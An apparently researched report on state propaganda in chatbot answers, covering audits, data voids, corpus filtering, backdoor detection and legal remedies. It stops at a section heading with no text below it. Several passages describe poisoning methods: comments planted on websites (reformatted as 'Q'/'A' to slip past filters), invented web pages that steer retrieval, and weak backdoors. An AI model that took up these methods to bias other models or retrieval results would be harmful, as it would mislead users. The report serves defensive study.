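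Churina and colleagues found that false beliefs carried over only imperfectly when they asked the same questions in other languages. A claim planted in Belarusian might therefore have little effect on answers in English. That would limit the damage, but a developer who checks for propaganda only in English could miss the claim.

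## Do chatbots repeat foreign propaganda, and does it come from training?

Chatbots sometimes repeat foreign propaganda. Auditors have reported finding it in anywhere from 5% to about 70% of answers, mainly because they asked different kinds of questions and counted different kinds of answers. For ordinary questions about the war in Ukraine, the rate is probably well under 10%. Most of the chatbots could search the web, so the audits provide little evidence of what the models learned in pretraining.

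### Five audits

The most quoted figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In March 2025 it published a test of ten chatbots on false stories from the Pravda network, and The Decoder reported the results in *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reused some of the claims NewsGuard had tested in a smaller test that April. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published an audit of claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation under EU sanctions. Miller (2026), who co-wrote the audit, summarises it in *AI Manipulation*.

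The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that assesses news sites, commissioned a test on subjects with almost no mainstream coverage and published it as *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). The largest audit appeared in *PNAS* in December 2026. Its authors, two Princeton researchers, describe it in Greene and Shapiro (2026), *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*

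| Audit | Models | Questions | Web search | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | Ten chatbots, including ChatGPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Grok | On 15 false stories spread by Pravda | Seven chatbots cited Pravda articles | Repeating the story | 33.5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot, Grok-2 | 13, giving 416 answers | Available | Confirming the false claim | 5% |
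| Demos | Five, including one from Mistral | On one operation's claims, giving 3,000 answers | On | Serving the operation's aim | 16.6% |
| GDI | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | On claims found mainly on pro-Kremlin sites, giving 128 answers per model | On | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Five, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | 6,000, drawn from Kremlin propaganda and news about Ukraine, giving nearly 90,000 answers | Some answers cited websites | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

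### How the choice of questions moves the rate

Alyukov and colleagues' data show how much the questions matter, because the researchers kept everything else the same. They put each question to each chatbot eight times on April 22, 2025, four times from Manchester and four from Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report. Three others covered broad claims that the press had widely debunked, such as American laboratories developing biological weapons in Ukraine. The remaining five closely followed obscure stories on Pravda sites.

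Their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), lists the questions that led a chatbot to cite a Pravda site. Microsoft's Copilot supplied 28 of the 34 citations:

| Questions put to Copilot | Answers | Answers citing Pravda | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broad claims | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| Five claims from NewsGuard | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Five obscure claims | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All 13 | 104 | 28 | 27% |

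An audit's result can depend on which questions the auditor asks. On the same day, Copilot never cited Pravda in response to broad questions, but cited it every time it was asked about a Ukrainian official stealing $46 million, biological laboratories in Armenia or NATO facilities in Odesa.

The wording of a question also matters. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots "Why did Zelenskyy ban Truth Social?" and six repeated the story as fact, according to the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available there. NewsGuard's question assumed the ban had happened, which invites a chatbot to explain it. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether Zelenskyy had banned Truth Social, and none of the 32 answers cited Pravda. Because NewsGuard's result counts chatbots that repeated the story and the other counts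 answers that cited Pravda, they don't show how much of the difference came from the wording.

Critics object that such questions are leading. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical blog post, relays a Swiss newspaper's report that NewsGuard confirmed writing prompts in which the chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood. It adds that NewsGuard declined to release the full list of prompts. Without that list, others cannot reproduce the 33.5% figure, which is a serious weakness in such a widely quoted number.

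Asking loaded questions is still reasonable, because people who have read a false story often ask about it as though it were true, and a good assistant should correct them. It is also useful to keep some questions private, because companies fix the failures that auditors show them. After NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), for example, Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the queries it had failed. These tests help find weaknesses, but their averages don't measure how often people encounter propaganda.

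### What counts as repeating propaganda?

GDI's 70% includes many answers that warned the reader. For example, when asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which it had not, Claude relayed the Russian Defense Ministry's claim that it had. But Claude added that it had found reports only from Russian state media and no independent confirmation. Under GDI's categories, this answer repeats the claim and flags it.

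When Claude repeated a claim, it presented the claim as true 28% of the time, and Mistral did so 48% of the time. If we count only the answers that presented a claim as true, the rates fall from 70% to about 20% for Claude and from 71% to about 34% for Mistral. These rates are still high, but much closer to those in the other audits.

Mistral's answers to the Volnoye question also varied across eight attempts. It sometimes found no evidence for the claim, sometimes attributed it to the ministry, with or without a warning, and sometimes stated it as fact. If GDI asked every question eight times, each model's 128 answers came from only 16 questions. Repeating a question shows how consistent a model is, but doesn't widen the range of subjects tested.

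Demos's result also depends on which answers are counted as repeating propaganda. It found that 16.6% of answers served the operation's aim and another 30.9% discussed its claims without identifying the source as sanctioned or illegitimate. Counting only the first group gives about one in six answers, while counting both gives nearly half. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), relaying a report in *The Observer*, reports that the remaining 52% directly rebutted the claims.

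Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of failing to distinguish answers that repeated false claims from answers that flagged them as disinformation. NewsGuard did make this distinction in at least some cases, because it counted 48.2% of answers as successful debunks, including some that cited Pravda pages. Without its coding rules, outsiders can't tell how it classified answers that neither clearly repeated nor clearly debunked a claim.

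Citations are a poor measure of whether a chatbot repeats propaganda. In Alyukov and colleagues' test, 34 answers cited Pravda, but only four used the link to support a false claim. Google's Gemini never cited Pravda, yet it gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a falsehood. Desmarais (2025) reports in *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* that almost one in five answers in an audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue linked to Russian state sources. That figure doesn't show whether those answers supported the sources' claims.

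Citations can still mislead readers. Ten of Alyukov and colleagues' 34 answers treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. According to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026), Reporters Without Borders has found that most chatbots give users access to content from Russian outlets under EU sanctions.

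### Which rate applies to ordinary users?

Greene and Shapiro's audit is the best guide to what someone asking about Ukraine is likely to see. They used software to generate thousands of questions from Kremlin propaganda and news reports, which left less room for an auditor to handpick questions likely to elicit propaganda. Even on the propaganda questions, the models' answers agreed with the Kremlin's narrative less than 10% of the time, and the rate was lower for ordinary news questions. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view of an event also cast doubt on it.

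Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, attribute the higher figures in earlier work to small question sets and opaque ways of choosing the questions. That explains much of the disagreement, but a low average doesn't refute GDI's result, because chatbots can do well on average over thousands of questions and still fail most of the time on a few subjects. GDI looked for those subjects, so its result is evidence only about them.

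Newer chatbots may also be better at debunking propaganda. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access about 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran, once neutrally and once as if each story were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, compared with 48.2% in NewsGuard's 2025 audit. The two tests used different stories and chatbots, so the improvement is uncertain, but NPR's scoring was fairly strict. To count as a debunking, an answer had to correct the claim at the start, analyse it accurately in the body and reach the right conclusion.

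NPR also compared chatbots with ordinary search engines, which most audits don't do. It counted a search as a failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than the search engines, although the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. Switching from a search engine to a chatbot probably reduces the risk on these stories. Google objected that the test queries were rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context.

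NPR and Alyukov and colleagues asked all their questions in English. The fact-checking group NORDIS found that chatbots answering in Finnish, Danish, Swedish and Norwegian linked to Pravda sites without warning users what the sites were. In work on the 2026 American elections, Greene, Shapiro and their partners found that every major commercial model answered voting questions much less accurately in Spanish than in English. Low rates of repeating propaganda in English may therefore not carry over to smaller languages.

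These audits may also miss slant that involves no false statement. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) examined features such as framing, emotional language and the choice of place names in models' answers about the war in Ukraine. It found stable leanings that standard tests of factual accuracy did not detect.

### Are data voids an alternative to grooming?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite Pravda because they run into data voids. A chatbot searches for sources on an obscure claim, finds only the sites that promote it, and uses them. The Pravda citations were concentrated in answers to questions about narrow claims, and none appeared in answers to broad questions. The researchers had expected successful grooming to produce citations across all types of question.

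Sadeghi (2025), who co-wrote the NewsGuard audit, argues in *AI and Data Voids* that propagandists exploit these gaps. This is a good reply, because a data void explains why the chatbot lacked better sources, but somebody still had to publish the false story. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target voids, but they think Pravda doesn't, because it copies pro-Kremlin material on every subject, including those the Western press covers well.

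That is evidence against careful targeting, but a network that publishes millions of pages will fill some voids even if it doesn't know where they are. The researchers' test also can't separate the two explanations very well, because both predict that chatbots will repeat more propaganda on obscure questions. Even deliberate, successful seeding would probably have most effect where few other pages discuss the subject, as the experiments with planted opinions suggest.

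Part of the disagreement is about what "grooming" means. Alyukov and colleagues define it as a form of data poisoning, which means it has to work through training. Sadeghi, in a later summary for the company Alethea, uses the term to mean publishing text at scale so that it becomes part of what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize". By Sadeghi's definition, grooming has already succeeded when a chatbot finds a Pravda page through a search.

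Some voids exist because reliable publishers block AI crawlers. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, points out that paywalls also create them. Other voids exist because the claimed event never happened. No newspaper will report that Russia failed to take Volnoye on a particular Sunday unless someone has noticed the claim that it did.

Anyone can also create a void by inventing a subject. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), researchers made up 56 topics, including a claim that small aircraft are always red, and generated a web page about each. They included details that would be easy to recognise in an answer, such as a fictitious "AeroColor Safety Study 2025". Demos describes a related technique, in which an operation spreads one story across many sites so that a single source looks like several. In Demos's audit, chatbots cited the Foundation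 to Battle Injustice's content through 437 different links.

Demos also found that 98% of the operation's pages that it checked let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, and took this as a sign that the operation wanted AI systems to use its pages. According to the flyingpenguin post, a common WordPress plugin automatically adds the instruction that allows this. The page for Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), a news story about the Demos audit, carries the same instruction, so the instruction is weak evidence of intent. But the chatbots did cite the operation's pages, whether or not the operation intended it.

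### What do the audits reveal about training?

NewsGuard's audit provides very little evidence that chatbots learn Russian propaganda from their training data. Seven of the ten chatbots it tested cited specific Pravda articles, which suggests that they found them through live search. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) nonetheless presented the result as evidence that Pravda articles had entered the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites the same result to explain why Russian propaganda was filtered out of a multilingual model's training text, though there may be other good reasons to do that.

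Timing is another reason to doubt the training explanation. NewsGuard's stories ran up to February 2025, and a chatbot tested by early March is unlikely to have trained on the latest ones. The Volnoye claim dates from July 2026, and Mistral's answers referred to August, so both models almost certainly found it online. Miller says explicitly that Demos was studying the manipulation of retrieved pages, which works "without touching the model at all".

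A citation still doesn't prove that the page caused the answer. The flyingpenguin post argues that Demos never ruled out models remembering the claims from training. A chatbot could already be inclined to repeat a claim and then find a page that supports it, or it could be agreeing with the question. Gemini's 14 false confirmations without a Pravda citation might have come from training, other websites or invention, and the audit can't show which.

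GDI's test of an exclusion list shows how hard it is to work out why a chatbot repeats propaganda. GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's search and compared 34 matched pairs of answers. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed, with 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. Other sites may have carried the same story, or the wording of the question may have mattered more than the sources. With only 34 pairs, chance could also have hidden a real effect.

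### A test that would isolate training

To find out what a model's parameters contribute, auditors would first have to turn off retrieval. NORDIS gives the right criterion, that a groomed model would repeat a Russian narrative even without searching. Auditors could meet it by downloading an open-weight model or by using a commercial model through a developer interface with no search tool. A useful test would then have four steps:

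1. **Choose old claims.** Each false story should have circulated well before the model's training data ends, so that the model had a chance to learn it.
2. **Write control claims.** For each real story, the auditors would invent a similar one that nobody has ever published, with the same level of detail.
3. **Ask about both in the same words.** If a model agrees with 12% of the real stories and 9% of the invented ones, most of its agreement comes from going along with the question. At most about three percentage points would be left for training to explain.
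4. **Ask open questions as well.** A model that volunteers an invented name or sum of money from a Pravda story, when the question didn't mention it, has probably learned the story somewhere.

Repeating the test with search turned on would show how much retrieval adds. For a similar reason, the researchers behind the invented aircraft story questioned ChatGPT about their topics before adding their pages to the web. Any detail from those pages that ChatGPT gave only afterwards must have come from retrieval.

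Even this test wouldn't show which publisher a model had learned from. To attribute an effect to Pravda, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the network's pages and one without. Researchers could do this cheaply by further training a small open model, much as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese scripted news.

Existing work answers only part of this question. Kamińska and Klynina questioned downloaded models directly, but they compared the effects of later training rather than pretraining. DFRLab didn't test whether Llama would endorse the false RT story it had memorised.

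Training can also make a model better at rejecting propaganda. According to NPR, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers about false stories once those articles enter the training data. A corpus that contains a Pravda story may also contain several articles debunking it, so an auditor who counted only the Pravda pages could wrongly expect the model to repeat the story.

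## Can developers filter state-seeded text out of a corpus?

Developers can easily remove text that a government publishes on its own known websites, but copies on other people's sites are much harder to find. A rule that bans state text or requires labels on it is only useful if someone can find the text. No developer has yet published evidence that removing state text changes a model's output.

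### Blocking known websites

A blocklist is the easiest tool to use. Developers already block spam and adult sites this way, so adding a few hundred state outlets takes almost no extra work. Tilde, a Latvian company, did this for TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters that covers 34 European languages. *TildeOpen LLM*, the company's March 2026 account of the work, reports that its team examined the 300 most common web domains in each language and removed the unsafe or low-quality ones. The team also used public and custom blacklists of Russian outlets under EU sanctions, the Pravda network and sites that Latvia's media regulator had restricted.

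A blocklist misses sites until someone adds them, and the Pravda network's operators keep opening new ones. A badly made list also blocks the wrong sites. Brandizzi's apparently blocked Slovak and Ukrainian newspapers with "Pravda" in their names.

State text copied onto other sites is a bigger problem. Only 12% of the Chinese documents that Waight and colleagues matched to state-coordinated text came from known government or news domains, so blocking all of those domains would have left the other 88% in the corpus. Official phrases also appeared on a machinery manufacturer's website, which no sensible blocklist would include.

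Developers have to compare wording to catch copies. Tilde's team used software that marks a paragraph as a duplicate when more than half of its five-word sequences have already appeared, and drops a whole document when duplicates make up more than half of it. This can catch a state article pasted into a longer page, but the software keeps the first copy it processes. The English collection was too large for the software, so the team relied on whatever deduplication the original corpora's builders had done.

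Tilde's team blocked websites before looking for duplicates. The state outlet's original article was therefore already gone, so a reprint on a private site had no match and could stay in the corpus. Developers could catch such reprints by setting the blocked pages aside and deleting paragraphs in the rest of the corpus that closely match them. They would still miss translations and thorough rewrites, and they would lose some independent journalism that quotes state agencies at length.

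### Removing whole topics

After the blocking, Tilde's team still found anti-Western and anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the Russian text. They sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, which groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. If those documents were of average length, they held about 4 billion tokens, two-fifths as many as all the Latvian text in the corpus.

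The team's reason was Russian law. Since March 2022, people in Russia who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have risked up to 15 years in prison, and in December 2022 the government extended its restrictions on what it calls LGBT propaganda. Russian text on these subjects therefore leans towards the state's position even when private citizens wrote it. A blocklist can't correct for that, because the missing opinions were never published. The team believed nobody had filtered a model's training data this way before.

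The method sorts documents by subject, not by the position they take. An exiled newspaper's report on the siege of Mariupol uses many of the same words as a state news agency's, so the filter probably deleted both. That could leave a data void in Russian, with less independent reporting to counter any propaganda that got through. Strict filtering may also have removed forums and other places where Russians discuss their society, as the team acknowledges.

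They applied the topic filter only to Russian, reasoning that writers in the corpus's other languages can express a range of views on these subjects. This is more convincing for Finnish than for Serbian, Hungarian or Turkish. Nearly all the state media pages that Li and colleagues found from Serbia, Hungary and Turkey came from controlled outlets, although private publishers there also print other views.

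Tilde didn't measure the filter's effect. Training TildeOpen took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, too much for the team to train a second version on unfiltered text for comparison. The team also ran no tests for political bias and warns that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. TildeOpen therefore shows that a fairly small company can filter by topic, but not whether doing so helps.

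A smaller experiment would be affordable. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, in about nine hours on four computing nodes. Tilde or another developer could train one model of that size with the deleted 5% and another without it, then ask both about the war. The result might not hold for a model 20 times larger, but it would be the first direct evidence on whether this kind of filter works.

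### Text that outsiders add to a page

Blocklists are no use against comments planted on a reputable newspaper's site. The usual quality filters don't help much either, because they score whole pages and a short comment barely changes a long article's score. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived curation, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the researchers didn't consider significant. Adding a filter for duplicate documents had no effect, because each planted comment was on a different page.

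The researchers suggest three changes to the way developers prepare data, none of which they tested:

- **Separate treatment of comments.** Extraction software could strip out comments, or put them through a stricter filter than the article above them.
- **Less weight for open pages.** Developers could flag or downweight pages where anyone can post without an account.
- **Comparison across crawls.** Developers could compare saved copies of the same page and treat it as riskier if new comments have appeared.

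Removing comments looks like the most practical option. WordPress, a popular publishing system, runs about 85% of the pages with comments, so software that recognised its layouts would work on most of them. The main drawback would be the loss of informal writing, which a model also needs to learn. Downweighting pages that allow comments would penalise good articles for what strangers might post below them.

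Comparing crawls would produce many false alarms, since new comments appear on any page with an active discussion. Common Crawl also saves only a sample of each site, so many pages have no earlier copy. The comparison might work better across sites, because the same unusual claim appearing under hundreds of unrelated articles between two crawls would be much more suspicious than one new comment.

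Filtering for suspicious formatting would be easy to evade. In the main experiment, the planted opinions were formatted as a chat between a user and an assistant, which a simple rule could detect. When the researchers changed the labels to "Q" and "A", as on an ordinary help page, the largest model kept almost as much of the bias after post-training: 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the chat format.

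Website owners can block some of this text before crawlers collect it, by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and moderating repetitive comments. The researchers' own test copies of WordPress allowed anonymous comments by default, and all three automated posting methods they tried worked. WordPress could therefore make such attacks harder by changing that default.

### Checking the finished model

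If planted text gets through, a developer can still look for its effects in the model. The largest public effort to detect backdoors this way was TrojAI, a programme that began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its organisers trained some models with backdoors and some without, and research teams competed to tell them apart. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

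**Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when testers can compare them with similar models known to be clean or poisoned. **Trigger inversion** starts from the bad behaviour and searches for an input that causes it. It was probably more successful, especially on larger models, but it takes far more computing.

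Detectors from four teams separated poisoned language models from clean ones with no ranking errors, but the organisers had admitted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, performance varied widely and was close to guessing in the worst case. In an earlier round, however, with models built to answer questions about a text, detectors lost very little accuracy on weak backdoors.

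The harmful-action backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted rarely worked, so an attacker who works through the open web would probably get a weak backdoor too. A weak backdoor could still be useful if millions of people used the model, since the attacker could try the trigger repeatedly.

Detectors also raised false alarms, because clean models learn shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and some of these look like deliberate backdoors. Removing a real backdoor is harder than detecting it. The teams could weaken backdoors by training the model further or cutting out parts of the network, but Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. The programme didn't cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and it did little work on finding poisoned documents before training.

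Even a perfect backdoor detector wouldn't find ordinary propaganda, which has no trigger. To find its effects, developers have to ask the model political questions, preferably in several languages, and judge the answers, as Waight and colleagues did. Any company could run such a test before each release. The test would reveal a slant but not the documents responsible for it. The developer could still try to correct the slant in post-training.

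Such tests are rarest in small languages. Tilde's team found no established bias tests for Latvian or Lithuanian, and few for most of the other languages they cared about. They decided against machine-translating American tests because stereotypes and political disputes differ from country to country.

A clean corpus also doesn't protect an assistant that searches the web. Li and colleagues had four models read state media articles before answering questions about disputed territories. The models agreed with Wikipedia on who controls each territory less often than when they answered from memory in 8 of 16 test settings, and more often in only two. Developers who filter training data for propaganda need to filter search results too.

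### Who decides what counts as propaganda?

Every blocklist depends on someone's judgement about which outlets belong on it. State Media Monitor's ratings are an obvious starting point because they cover most of the world. Its *2025 State Media Study* (2025) defines state-controlled outlets as those that are fully subordinate to the authorities and serve as their propaganda arms. The study calls a public or state-run outlet "captured" if the authorities use their power over its governance to shape what it publishes.

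These categories are broad. The State Media Monitor (2025) summary classes 512 of the 606 outlets surveyed, about 85%, as captured or controlled. A developer who blocked all of them would lose Al Jazeera and the Kenya News Agency along with RT. The ratings measure a government's power over an outlet, not the accuracy of its articles, and a controlled agency's football results are as reliable as any other outlet's.

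Ratings also change, and a change can relabel millions of old pages. The index listed the U.S. Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, as independent from 2022 to 2024 and has listed it as state-controlled since 2025. An earlier version of State Media Monitor's *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* attributes the change partly to President Trump's March 2025 executive order to dismantle the agency and partly to the appointment of politically aligned managers. The current entry, *U.S. Agency for Global Media (USAGM)* (2025), adds evidence about editorial decisions, including a January 2026 NPR report that an executive had urged editors at Voice of America's Persian service not to book guests who might criticise Trump.

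There are good grounds for the new rating, but it is a poor guide to older articles. Li and colleagues apply the 2025 ratings to every year, so 58.3% of the American state media pages in their English data count as controlled, whereas none would under the 2024 ratings. Most of those roughly nine million pages predate the executive order. A developer who blocked the agency's sites today would delete more than a decade of reporting because of later changes to the newsroom.

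Some of the relabelling also results from applying the rating to too many outlets. State Media Monitor applies it only to the agency's federal broadcasters, Voice of America and the Office of Cuba Broadcasting. Radio Free Europe and Radio Free Asia are separate non-profit corporations that receive the agency's grants and, according to the index, need individual assessments. Li and colleagues put all four under one label. Developers could avoid both problems by rating each outlet separately and matching each article to the rating for the year it appeared, although the index's monitoring goes back only to 2021.

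Private rating companies face a different difficulty, government investigation, as NewsGuard's dispute with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shows. In May 2025 the FTC, which enforces competition law, ordered NewsGuard to hand over records about its ratings and methods going back to 2018. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson says the inquiry concerns whether companies illegally coordinated advertising boycotts of publishers. Before becoming chairman, he had accused NewsGuard of leading such boycotts against conservative media.

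NewsGuard calls the inquiry retaliation for its journalism and says it applies the same apolitical criteria to every outlet. It also objects to a condition the FTC attached to the merger of two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, because the condition in effect stops Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings. Its February 2026 complaint (NewsGuard, 2026) cites a Supreme Court ruling that it isn't the government's job to decide the right balance of private expression.

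The FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records on April 16, 2026, saying it no longer needed them because it had settled with three more advertising companies, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. The settlement bars those companies from directing advertising according to "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" unless a client explicitly asks. A judge then refused to block the FTC's restrictions while the case continued, because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and in October the appeal judges questioned its lawyer about what harm it had suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*.

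These restrictions apply to advertising companies, not AI developers. But a developer that filtered a corpus by reliability ratings would be making much the same kind of judgement that the FTC has restricted in advertising, and might reasonably worry about attracting the FTC's attention. If NewsGuard's constitutional argument succeeds, it would probably help protect developers' choices too. Meanwhile, a narrow blocklist based on ownership is easier to defend than a broad one based on accuracy, though it leaves more false stories in the corpus.

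### What filtering costs small languages

Removing every controlled outlet would cut about 0.2% of the pages from a recent English corpus, nearly 6% from a Khmer one and about 10% from a Uyghur one. Many of the lost pages would be clean, edited prose about subjects such as sport or farming, which is hard to replace in a language with little other text.

Filtering mistakes also matter more in these languages. To make up for the shortage of text, Tilde's team repeated the data in some small languages up to two and a half times during training. The average Latvian document appeared 2.35 times. A Latvian propaganda article that the filters missed would typically have appeared more than twice, and wrongly removing a good article would have lost as many appearances.

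Developers could keep more text by filtering state outlets by topic and discarding only their political coverage. Tilde was less selective, blocking listed outlets completely and filtering only the remaining text by topic. But someone who reads the language has to check the topic clusters. Tilde's own staff could do this for Latvian, while a large American company may have nobody who reads Uyghur.

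Without such a reader, the company would probably depend on an international index, which can give outlets with opposite views the same label. Radio Free Asia said in February 2026 that it had resumed its Uyghur service, according to State Media Monitor. A developer who copied Li and colleagues' grouping would delete that service's reporting along with the Chinese government's, losing some of the little Uyghur text that contradicts Beijing.

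## Could export controls, import rules or sanctions protect training data?

Developers can choose to remove state text from a corpus, or a government could try to force them to with the legal tools it already uses on weapons parts, suspect software and hostile broadcasters. Most of these tools would do little to protect training data. Export controls apply to things leaving a country, and the main American powers over foreign technology exempt published information. The EU's ban on RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets is a better fit, but it covers distributing their content to the public, which probably doesn't include training a model on it.

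### Controls on what leaves a country

An export control starts with a list of goods, software or technical knowledge. A company must apply for a licence to send a listed item abroad. Officials check who will receive the item and what they will do with it, and can refuse a licence on that basis. Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024) describes such a system for items with both civilian and military uses, in which China's commerce ministry can consult companies before it publishes the list. Under a 2025 Chinese notice on rare earths and some chip and AI items, officials were to refuse licences for military users by default, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*.

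China plans to apply this kind of control to much more of its AI industry. On October 16, 2026, it published a draft that would add 40 technologies to its export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on "national key sensitive data". Officials had earlier talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting transfers of key training data, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

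Beijing therefore treats some training data as a strategic asset, but the draft is meant to keep that data from foreigners rather than to keep foreign text out. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Public consultation closed on November 15, and exporters have to register certain transfers until the final rules appear. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) presents the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* says Chinese companies have reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and limit the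 use of their technology abroad.

American export rules also exempt most published information, since requiring a licence can't keep information secret when anyone can download it. State propaganda is meant to be public, so a similar exemption would cover nearly all of it.

Instead of controlling exports, a government could require a licence to import text. The importer would be whoever runs the crawler, and officials couldn't assess billions of pages one by one. Checking the end user wouldn't help either, because the danger comes from the supplier and the end user is the developer the rule is meant to protect. In practice, officials would have to list banned publishers instead of banned items, which would make the rule a sanction.

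### American rules on foreign technology and data

Under an executive order of May 2019, the US Commerce Department can block deals in information and communications technology when a "foreign adversary", such as China or Russia, owns, controls or directs the supplier. In June 2024 the department used this power to ban Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software in the United States. Officials could enforce the ban because Kaspersky had products, resellers and paying customers.

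The same power might cover a foreign company that sold example answers for post-training or supplied the software that filters a corpus. That could be useful, since a few bad examples can do more damage in post-training than in pretraining. But the power probably wouldn't cover news articles collected by a crawler, because an article isn't software or a communications service and the crawler doesn't make a deal with the publisher.

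The Justice Department's rule on bulk data transfers, which took effect in April 2025, is even less relevant. It restricts transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data, such as genomes, health records and precise locations, to China, Russia and several other countries. The rule limits what those governments can learn about Americans but doesn't restrict what they publish.

Both rules rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president restrict foreign commerce during a declared emergency. Congress amended the act in 1988 so that presidents couldn't use it to block "informational materials". In 1994 it extended the exemption to all formats and media and added news wire feeds to the listed examples of such materials. A president who used the act to keep articles from the Russian agency TASS out of American corpora would almost certainly lose in court.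 Congress could pass a new law without the exemption, but it would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

### The right to receive foreign propaganda

The Supreme Court considered a similar restriction in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A 1962 law required the post office to hold unsealed mail from abroad if officials judged it to be "communist political propaganda". The addressee had to return a card from the post office to receive the item. Corliss Lamont, an American who published pamphlets, sued after the post office held a copy of the *Peking Review*.

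The Court struck down the law without dissent. The law required people to tell the government that they wanted communist propaganda before they could get their mail, and the justices thought this would deter many of them, especially teachers and officials who might fear for their jobs. The Court based its decision on the addressee's rights, so it didn't need to decide whether a publisher in Beijing had rights too.

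A law against training on RT would be a heavier restriction than the reply card in *Lamont*, because developers couldn't get the text by requesting it. The government's best argument is probably that collecting billions of pages as raw material differs from reading them, and that anyone who wants RT's opinions could still visit its website. *Lamont* doesn't settle whether that difference matters. But chatbot users also receive information, and developers make editorial choices when they decide what a model learns from. If a court treated the law as a restriction on speech because of its message, the government would have to prove a compelling need and show that no milder measure would work. That would be difficult on present evidence, because chatbots seldom endorse Kremlin narratives and nobody has shown that removing state text from a corpus makes them do so less often.

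Supporters of a training ban might point to *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. An appeals court had accepted two justifications, that China could collect data on Americans and that it could secretly manipulate what they saw. The Supreme Court relied only on data collection. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that the Court was right not to endorse the manipulation argument, which supporters of a training ban would need.

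Labeling requirements are easier to defend in court than rules that block material. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the US Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules for three Canadian films that the government had classed as "political propaganda", because the rules didn't stop anyone from showing or watching the films.

### The EU's ban on RT and Sputnik

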